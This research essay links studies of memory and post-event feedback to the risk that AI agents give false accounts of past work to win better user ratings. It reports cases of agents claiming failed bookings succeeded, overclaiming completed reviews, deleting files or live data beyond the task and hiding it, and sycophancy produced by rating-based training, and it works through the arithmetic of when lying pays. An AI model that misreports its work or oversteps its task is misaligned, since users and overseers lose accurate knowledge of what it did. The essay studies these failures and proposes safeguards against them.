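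Witnesses are also poor judges of whether feedback has influenced them. In the 2003 experiment, 65% of those who had received confirmation denied that it had affected how certain they said they were. Among witnesses who denied any influence, average certainty was 67% for those told they were right and 41% for those told they were wrong. Among those who admitted being influenced, the averages were 76% and 47%, a gap only slightly larger.

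The result is well replicated. *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* combines studies of 7,000 people from the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia and finds that confirming feedback reliably inflates witnesses' reports. Slides on the National Academies website put the effect at 0.58 standard deviations for how good a view witnesses say they had and 0.48 for how much attention they say they paid.

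Telling witnesses that they chose wrongly seems to have less effect than telling them they chose correctly. In the 2003 experiment, it did not significantly lower their ratings, although it had lowered recalled certainty in 1998. Douglass and Steblay (2006), in *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses*, also found smaller effects for this kind of feedback, and they found that feedback had smaller effects on more factual questions, such as how long the culprit had been in view. If confirmation changed witnesses' memory of the crime, one might expect them to remember seeing the culprit for longer as readily as they remember seeing the culprit better. The difference suggests that feedback mainly changes answers that people have to make up on the spot, as they usually do with ratings.

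### How much an injection hurt

Witnesses in these experiments had watched a stranger on a screen, whereas Bruck, Ceci and colleagues (1995), in *I Hardly Cried When I Got My Shot!*, studied five-year-olds' own experience of a routine vaccination. Once each child had calmed down, a research assistant said that the injection had hurt, that it had not hurt, or just that it was over, and gave the child a lollipop and a sticker.

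A week later, 75 children rated the pain on a five-step scale made of poker chips and their crying on a row of six cartoon faces. The assistant's remark made no significant difference. Average pain ratings were 3.5, 3.5 and 3.6 in the three groups. One reason may be that other people had contradicted the assistant. According to their parents' diaries, about a third of the children who had heard that the injection hurt were later told that they had been brave or that injections don't hurt, and a third of those who had heard that it didn't hurt were later told the opposite. Most children were also sore for two or three days.

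About 11 months later, an interviewer visited 66 of the children three times over two weeks. She told half of them that the doctor and the assistant remembered them being brave and not crying at all, and said nothing to the others about how they had reacted. On a fourth visit, the children who had been told they were brave rated the pain at 1.9 and their crying at 2.7, compared with 2.5 and 3.6 for the others.

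Bruck and colleagues emphasise how much each group's ratings had changed since the first week. This probably overstates the effect, because the "brave" group happened to start with higher ratings for both pain (3.7 against 3.3) and crying (3.6 against 3.0). The differences between the groups' final ratings, 0.6 for pain and 0.9 for crying, are safer estimates. Both are slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

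The interviewer also gave some children false details about who had done what, telling 34 of them that the assistant had given the injection, when the doctor had. By the last visit, 11 of the 34 said so themselves, compared with one of the other 32. More than a third of the 34 also said that the assistant had given them a checkup, which nobody had suggested and none of the other children reported. These false details made no detectable difference to the children's ratings of pain or crying, though a suggestion about the child's own distress did.

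It is unclear whether the children remembered less pain, and the paper deliberately refers to influencing children's "reports". The interviewer who had praised their bravery also collected their ratings, so they may have been trying to please her. Bruck and colleagues argue that a wish to please could not explain the invented checkup. That is a good argument about the children's factual errors, but it doesn't apply to the ratings, because there the children only repeated what the interviewer had told them three times.

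### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, and handed over the chosen photograph so that the person could explain the choice. On some trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. People usually did not notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring the face they had just rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness.

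Choice blindness also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues secretly switched jams and teas that supermarket shoppers had just chosen. Shoppers often missed the switch, even between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam. Some had been promised their chosen product as a gift, but according to the British Psychological Society, they were no better at detecting the switch. The *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) reports that the trick has also worked with faces presented by an animated character on a screen.

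*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether giving people false information about a choice they made seconds earlier changes what they like afterwards. Forty people chose one face from each of 15 pairs of photographs. In three of the pairs, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had rejected and presented it as their choice. They explained their choices for six pairs, including the three switched ones, and rated both faces in each. They then chose from all the pairs again, without any switches, and finally rated every face separately.

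When the experimenter had handed over the right photograph, people made the same choice the second time in 93.3% of cases, compared with 56.6% after a switch. In the first ratings, on a ten-point scale, people rated the face they had originally chosen 1.49 points above the other when there was no switch and 0.35 points below it when there was. This difference of 1.84 points between the two conditions had shrunk to about 1.0 by the final ratings. Most of the remaining difference came from higher ratings of the face they had originally rejected.

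People noticed about a third of the switches, some only when they looked back at the end. Their second choice matched their first 82.5% of the time when they had noticed the switch and 43.8% of the time when they had not. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of being fooled, because someone with only a slight preference is both less likely to notice a switch and more likely to change their mind anyway. The gap between 93.3% and 56.6% doesn't have this problem, because it includes every switch and the experimenter chose at random which choices to switch.

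People also tend to like faces more after seeing them for longer, and a switch gave them extra time with the rejected face. In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues openly handed some people the face they had rejected to look at for ten seconds. These people repeated their first choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% when they had looked at the face they had chosen, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate group, secret switches lowered the rate of repeated choices from 83.3% to about 62%.

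The data don't rule out exposure as part of the explanation, although the researchers conclude that it cannot be the mechanism. Each percentage is based on only 60 choices, and a real ten-point drop would account for almost half of the effect of the switches in that experiment. Exposure is a weaker explanation for the first experiment, because people there went on to look at and rate both faces, yet the effect was larger.

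### Remembering the face but not the choice

A changed preference does not show that memory has changed. Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015) tested memory directly in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*. On a computer, 37 students chose one face from each of 36 pairs. After eight of these choices, the program showed them the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it. About 15 minutes later, the students saw pairs that each contained a face from the first task and a similar new one. They had to pick the face they had seen before, then say whether they had chosen it earlier.

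Participants recognised the faces about equally well whether or not there had been a switch (91.2% and 88.9%). After a switch, they were worse at remembering which face they had chosen (61.8% correct, compared with 78.1% without a switch). When they had not noticed the switch, only 43.6% of their answers were correct. Pärnamets and colleagues call this worse than guessing, but the figure is based on roughly 110 answers and could easily be chance variation around 50%.

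The students could have been wrong about their choice while remembering the experiment fairly well. The program had displayed a face and falsely identified it as the one they had chosen. Many may have remembered that screen correctly and been wrong because they believed it.

Accepting a false account of one's own judgement does not always affect later memory. Pärnamets and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach in which false feedback about the numerical ratings people had given to faces had no effect on how accurately they later recalled those ratings. Perhaps a number is easier to remember than a choice between two similar faces.

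False information about which option people chose can also change what they remember about the options. People tend to remember the option they chose as having had more good features, and the one they rejected as having had more bad ones. In a 2007 study that Pärnamets and colleagues describe, Linda Henkel and Mara Mather misled people about which option they had chosen a week earlier. The participants then had a more favourable memory of the option they wrongly believed they had chosen. This is the reverse of a false detail leading to a new opinion, because the false belief about the choice came first and distorted the details.

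These findings don't settle whether the altered memory in choice blindness causes the altered preference, because Johansson and colleagues measured later preferences without testing people's memory of their choices, and Pärnamets and colleagues tested memory without asking people to choose again. Both teams favour self-perception theory, which holds that people work out what they like partly by observing what they seem to have done. On this account, people who think they chose something have a reason to like it, even if they can't recall choosing it.

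### Egg salad, yoghurt and belief

Studies of food have most directly tested whether people must remember a false event for it to affect their behaviour. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* (2008), Elke Geraerts and colleagues falsely suggested to 180 people that eating egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe this after first denying it. These people ate fewer egg salad sandwiches, both soon afterwards and four months later.

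Researchers can randomly assign who receives a suggestion but not who believes it. People who already disliked egg salad may have found the suggestion easier to believe, which would explain some of the difference in what they ate.

A 2012 study of 122 people by Alan Scoboria and colleagues had a better control. They told some people that spoiled peach yoghurt had made them ill in childhood, and told others only that this had happened to other children. In what seemed to be a taste test a week or a month later, people who had received the personal suggestion ate less peach yoghurt, but no less of the other foods. The story about other children had no effect, so disgust at the thought of spoiled yoghurt was not enough to change what people ate.

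Neither study separates belief from recollection well. Daniel Bernstein, Scoboria and Rebecca Arnold tried to do so in *The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events* (2015), which pools eight experiments with 1,369 people. Some suggestions were unpleasant, like the egg salad story, and others were pleasant, such as having loved asparagus on first trying it. In the researchers' statistical model, the suggestions changed how much people liked a food by changing how strongly they believed the event had happened. People who believed in the event without remembering it changed their preferences and intentions about as much as people who also had a memory of it. The pleasant suggestions had stronger effects than the unpleasant ones.

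This is good evidence, but it comes from a statistical model of who believed what, and the outcomes were mostly what people said they liked or would eat. When Scoboria and colleagues measured actual eating in 2012, people who reported a false memory of the spoiled yoghurt cut back the most. Recollection may therefore affect what people do beyond the effect of belief, or it may only be a sign of stronger belief. It is hard to tell which, because few people in such experiments develop a false memory.

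People's ratings can change without a vivid false memory. The witnesses raised their ratings after one sentence that described nothing they could picture, and people's taste in food changed because of an event they believed had happened but could not remember. However, the false information had to be relevant to the judgement. Hearing that they had been brave changed the children's ratings of the injection, but a false belief about who had given it did not.

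## Agents that discuss past work with users who will rate them

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder. The agent sorts the documents but also deletes some old files without being told to. A week later the user asks where the files went, and the agent replies, "As you asked, I removed the old files." The user then rates the agent's work.

Like Loftus's question about the barn, this reply assumes something false, that the user requested the deletion. To reject it, the user has to be sure they never asked. Someone who exchanged dozens of messages about the folder may well conclude that they asked and forgot. The deletion then looks like the user's own decision, so it no longer counts against the agent.

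In the studies of food, believing that an event had happened changed people's preferences about as much as remembering it did. Similarly, a user who believes they made the request might rate the work much as they would if they remembered making it.

### When a false account pays

The worry is that an agent's account of a task it has done could change what the user remembers or believes about the task, and therefore how the user rates it in retrospect. If the developer then trains the agent on such ratings, the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever came before the high ones.

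A simple model shows when this chain would favour false accounts. Let *s* be the chance that a false account changes the user's memory or belief, and *G* the rating gained when it does. Let *d* be the chance that the user detects the falsehood, and *P* the rating lost when that happens. On average, a false account changes the rating by *sG* − *dP*, so it pays when

*s* × *G* > *d* × *P*.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A user who remembers the agent's failure gives 2 stars, one who has forgotten it gives 5, and one who catches the agent in a falsehood gives 1. A false account therefore gains the agent 3 stars if it changes the user's memory and loses it 1 star if the user detects it. If it changes the memory of one user in four, the expected gain is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 stars per user, so it raises the agent's average rating unless at least 75% of users detect it.

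That threshold depends heavily on how bad the failure was. The following table keeps *s* at 25%, a forgotten failure at 5 stars and a detected falsehood at 1 star:

| Rating if the user remembers the failure | Gain | Loss | Detection rate at which the false account stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 4 | 0 | None |
| 2 stars | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 stars | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| 4 stars | 1 | 3 | 8% |

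On a five-star scale, an agent that has already earned the lowest rating can't be rated any lower for giving a false account, so the incentive to give one is strongest after the worst failures. Honesty may also raise the rating. If the agent admits the deletion, restores the files and gets 3 stars for it, the third row applies and the false account is a much worse choice.

The 75% threshold also assumes that the 25% is a share of all users. If it is a share of only those who fail to detect the falsehood, detection reduces the gain as well as adding a loss, and the threshold falls to about 43%. Nobody knows the value of *s* for agents. The invented 25% is close to the police chatbot's net effect on the first day, but that chatbot had instructions to mislead people.

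### Selection without intent

An agent could learn to give false accounts without aiming to deceive anyone. Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent asked the same question many times will give slightly different accounts. A few may falsely include "as you asked" because people often write that when they report on work. If users rate those accounts higher, training on those ratings makes such accounts more common.

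Suppose 1% of accounts initially contain the false phrase and 25% of users detect it. With the other numbers from the example, false accounts average 2 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 2.5 stars, compared with 2 for honest ones. If each round of training scaled the frequency of each kind of account in proportion to its rating, the odds of a false account would grow by a quarter every round. After 21 rounds, just over half of all accounts would be false. Real training methods use different arithmetic, but they also reinforce whatever scored well, regardless of the reason.

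The developer need not intend it either. Someone who looked only at the ratings would see an agent that was getting better.

### Training on approval

The first evidence that training can do this came from two 2024 papers on small models that developers have since replaced. Both concern reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its usual form, people judge a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score well with the second.

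Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes models better or only more convincing. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the programmers had ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. These are the percentages of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct:

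| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, trained on general preferences between chatbots | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, trained to pass two simple tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they were not careless. The reading model had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the training signal was responsible.

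The results of this study don't depend on changes in anyone's memory, because the evaluators had the passage or program in front of them. But they had too little time to study it properly and relied partly on what the model had written. A user rating last month's work has less information than these evaluators did.

The other paper comes closer to an agent's account of its own work. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), an assistant tries to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. A language model played the users and tended to give poor feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or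 carried on as if it had never tried to book.

The assistant had safety training and behaved almost entirely well at first. The training method found the lies only by random sampling, so this directly demonstrates that selection is enough to produce them. In the model above, *d* was close to zero because the simulated users could not check the assistant's claims. They also had no memory of the booking, so the assistant was filling a gap rather than altering a memory.

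Two further results from Williams and colleagues suggest the problem could be hard to notice. In simulated conversations about personal problems, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, yet the assistant learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. An agent could likewise learn to give false accounts only to people who seldom check, and a high average detection rate would then offer little protection. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant in the booking task didn't learn to lie, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead.

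On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the effect of the ratings alone is uncertain.

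Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the users who tried it before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The company was using people's approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked, so a false account that pleased users would pass the same test.

More recent work describes the same problem with AI raters. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) discusses Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts how a computer will respond to an agent's commands. During training, the model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. This kind of text does not affect all judges equally. In another test the paper mentions, persuasive text with no information about the task won less than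 1% of comparisons.

### Ratings given after the outcome

When users rate an assistant before they can see the results of its advice, one remedy is to collect the ratings later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had evaluators give feedback only after seeing a simulated outcome. In their main example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the shopping assistant knows that none of the three on offer has it. An assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that some did, and customers were pleased until the television arrived, whereas one trained on ratings given after the simulated purchase learned to admit that none did.

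The researchers used language models as the customers in training, then tested the assistants on 200 people. Participants chatted with one of them, decided whether to buy, and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers then told buyers whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again:

| Assistant trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Benefit to the customer | Regret rate (%) |
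|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64 |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23 |

The benefit is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

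Liang and colleagues explain the result mathematically. When people rate an interaction immediately, they are in effect estimating its value by averaging over the outcomes they expect:

rating ≈ Σ *b*(*x*) × *v*(*x*),

where *b*(*x*) is how likely they think outcome *x* is and *v*(*x*) is how much they would value it. An assistant can raise this sum by improving the outcome or by making people more optimistic. Feedback after the outcome replaces *b* with something the assistant's reply cannot influence. Even a simulation by the AI itself will do, provided that it does not take the conversation into account, since the assistant then has no reason to distort it.

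The same sum applies when a user looks back on finished work, except that *b* is now their belief about what happened. If that belief comes from the agent's account, the agent can again raise its rating by changing the belief. A late rating is better than an early one only if the user has independent information about the result. In the shopping experiment, the researchers supplied that information. If the assistant had written to customers a week later to say that their new television met their requirement, "as we discussed", some might have believed it.

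In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The remedy it first announced was to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help against flattery, which people may tire of. It would help less against false accounts of past work, because long-term satisfaction depends on what users remember and believe about that work.

### False reports from agents in use

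Agents already give many inaccurate accounts of their work. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports by coding agents, taken from real conversations with software developers, against records of what the agents had done. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37%). "Unfaithful" includes claims that went beyond the evidence as well as false ones, so fewer than 37% of the reports may have contained a false claim.

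In one case, an agent reported "Done" after merging some changes, passing 225 tests and sending the result to the wrong copy of the project. In another, an agent said the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when there were 10. The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, and only 4% misreported which actions it had taken or when. The study was about agents' own actions and results, so it provides little evidence of how often they misreport what users had asked for.

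Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested agents under more controlled conditions. They gave 12 models sets of files to review, such as a software project or a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked them to report how they had gone about it. All the material in each set fitted within what the models could process at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. These were the results of 1,140 runs:

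| Outcome | Runs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw something from every file | 366 | 32.1 |
| Skipped files and said so | 152 | 13.3 |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7 |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9 |

Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. The false claim gave the user no reason to check the files again, though it did not cause the agents to miss the defects.

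Smyth and colleagues did not pressure the agents to lie, and their definition of overclaiming requires no judgement about intent. They cite Tang and colleagues' analysis of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. Yang and colleagues add that this share grew over time.

Huxiu's *AI Agent掩盖错误风险* (2026) describes how an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live data in July 2025 and wrongly said that nobody could recover it. In February 2026, a user of an agent called CoFounderGPT reported that the agent had repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault that was still there. When the user asked why, it replied that it hadn't wanted them to be angry. This explanation fits the incentive model but is weak evidence for it, because it is also the agent's own account of its behavior.

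OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI systems can misreport their own work. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that ChatGPT may claim to have done a great job building a website when it has not, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI research finds AI models can scheme and deliberately deceive users* (2025). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely told a user it had not done something.

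None of this shows that users' ratings caused the false reports. A coding agent may claim success because it misread a test result, because most reports in its training data describe success, or because an automated grader rewarded confident endings. Smyth and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what graders seem to reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty. That is the same kind of incentive, but it doesn't involve a user or memory.

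### Reasons to expect honest accounts

False accounts would probably often fail to benefit the agent, partly because agents leave records. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a 2026 catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took some step to conceal what it had done. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine checks could have caught them all. However, the catalogue covers only known incidents, so it cannot include any in which the evidence disappeared and nobody found out.

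The user in the folder example could also search the conversation for the request, but they might not. In Møller and Pierri's experiment, many people accepted a deceptive assistant's answers about a video that they could have consulted. People check when they have doubts, and a successful false account doesn't raise any. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses AI models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from users' responses. That could work well for failures that annoy people, but it will tend to miss a false account that everyone believes.

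A user who catches an agent giving a false account of its past work may distrust everything else it says or stop using it, as well as giving it a lower rating. If a user has a 10% chance of catching each false account, they have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. Over a long working relationship, honesty could easily be the better policy. But training responds only to what the developer measures. If a customer leaves in June because of something the agent said in March, the loss affects the agent's training only if someone traces it back to that conversation.

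Yang and colleagues' study gives some idea of how users react. When a user had challenged an unfaithful report, 40% of sampled user messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more turns. These figures don't measure *P*, which is only the extra loss from catching the agent in a falsehood, because in many of these cases the work itself had also failed. Measuring *P* would require a comparison with users whose agents had failed and admitted it.

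Developers also train their models to be honest and increasingly audit them for false claims of completion. The benchmark results suggest that this can help but has not solved the problem. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had skipped files, it disclosed this in 41% of runs, compared with 4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Each ran in its own company's software, which may explain part of the difference. Rules against false statements also may not prevent omissions. xAI's Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but in another 66% it did not mention that the review was incomplete.

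An accurate account can improve a user's memory. Neutral questions from a chatbot helped witnesses remember more a week later, and an accurate summary of the traffic accident helped people choose the right sign. An agent that never discussed past work would leave users to rate it on whatever they happened to remember, so their ratings could be inaccurate and unfair to the agent.

### Tested and untested links

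Researchers have tested each link in the chain separately, mostly in settings unlike the one that matters:

| Link | Best evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agents give false accounts of their work | Real coding sessions and the file-review benchmark | How often they misreport what the user asked for |
| False accounts change what people remember or believe | Experiments with chatbots, AI summaries and edited images | Whether this happens with work that people did with an agent themselves |
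| The change affects their ratings | Studies of witnesses, choices and food | Whether people would rate an agent's work differently |
| Training on ratings makes misleading outputs more common | Wen and colleagues with human evaluators, Williams and colleagues with simulated users | Whether it also happens when the rating depends on an altered memory |

None of these studies tests the whole chain. The evidence is weakest for the middle two links, because nobody in the studies of those links rated an agent. The effects multiply, so moderate uncertainty about each link leaves a lot of uncertainty about the total. If a false account changes the beliefs of 20% of users, and half of those users change their rating, only 10% of ratings change. Training on millions of ratings could still pick up a difference that small.

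An experiment on the middle links would be fairly easy. People could work with an agent that makes a known mistake and return a week later. Researchers would randomly assign them to receive no account of the work, an accurate one or a false one, then ask what they remembered and how they would rate the work. Researchers could use the group with no account as a baseline to calculate a net effect, and compare the other two groups to see whether lying leads to higher ratings than honesty. If false accounts did not raise ratings, there would be little reason to worry about the last link.

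### Designing agents and their rewards

Developers can take several easy precautions before that experiment is done, and these would be sensible whatever its result. The simplest is to ask users for their own view before the agent gives its account. The question should be neutral, such as "What did you want done with the folder, and how did it turn out?" A question like "Were you happy with how I removed the old files you no longer wanted?" gives users details they should be recalling themselves. Witnesses who thought privately about their view of a crime before receiving feedback were largely unaffected by the feedback, and users who have already formed an opinion may be similarly resistant.

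The question should also be open-ended, because detailed questions can make people more susceptible to later misinformation. An early rating can still be wrong, since the user may not yet know about the deleted files. A developer could collect one rating before the agent's account and another after it. Ratings that regularly rose after accounts of failed work would be a warning sign.

Agents should also avoid confirming recollections that they have not checked. The police chatbot in the robbery experiment showed how much a confident confirmation might add to a false suggestion. If the user says, "I suppose I told you to delete those," the agent should look up the conversation and quote the relevant message, or say that it can find no such request. If it no longer has the record, it should say that it cannot tell.

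The same applies to whatever the agent volunteers. An account is much easier to check if each statement comes with the record that supports it, such as the user's message, the command the agent ran or the list of deleted files. The surrounding software should keep these records where the agent cannot edit them. Linking to a real record is still not enough if the record doesn't establish the claim. The agent that reported "Done" could have linked to 225 tests that really had passed, but they would not have shown that the work had reached the right place.

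Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the preceding records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims that human annotators had found, compared with 60% when the researchers simply asked the same AI model to find them. The annotators had accepted about 9% of the claims it flagged. In the two-star example, an 87% detection rate would make false accounts a losing strategy even if every undetected one fooled the user, since the agent would gain at most 0.13 × 3 = 0.39 stars and lose 0.87. The warning would have to reach the user before the rating, or count directly in the agent's reward.

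An agent trained against such a detector may learn to avoid the claims that the detector recognises and mislead users in another way, such as by not mentioning the deletion. Williams and colleagues found the same risk with their filter. Developers should therefore check for omissions too, and keep some checks out of training to see whether the agent has learned to get around the others.

The most direct solution is to stop rewarding agents for ratings that depend on their own accounts of the work. The developer can still read those ratings to learn what users think. For training, it could use ratings that users give before they read any account, or after they see the result from an independent source, as in the shopping experiment. Better still, it could base rewards on the state of the work, such as whether the folder contains what the user asked for. AI judges need the same protection as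 people, because a judge that reads only the agent's report is in much the same position as a user who remembers nothing else about the work.
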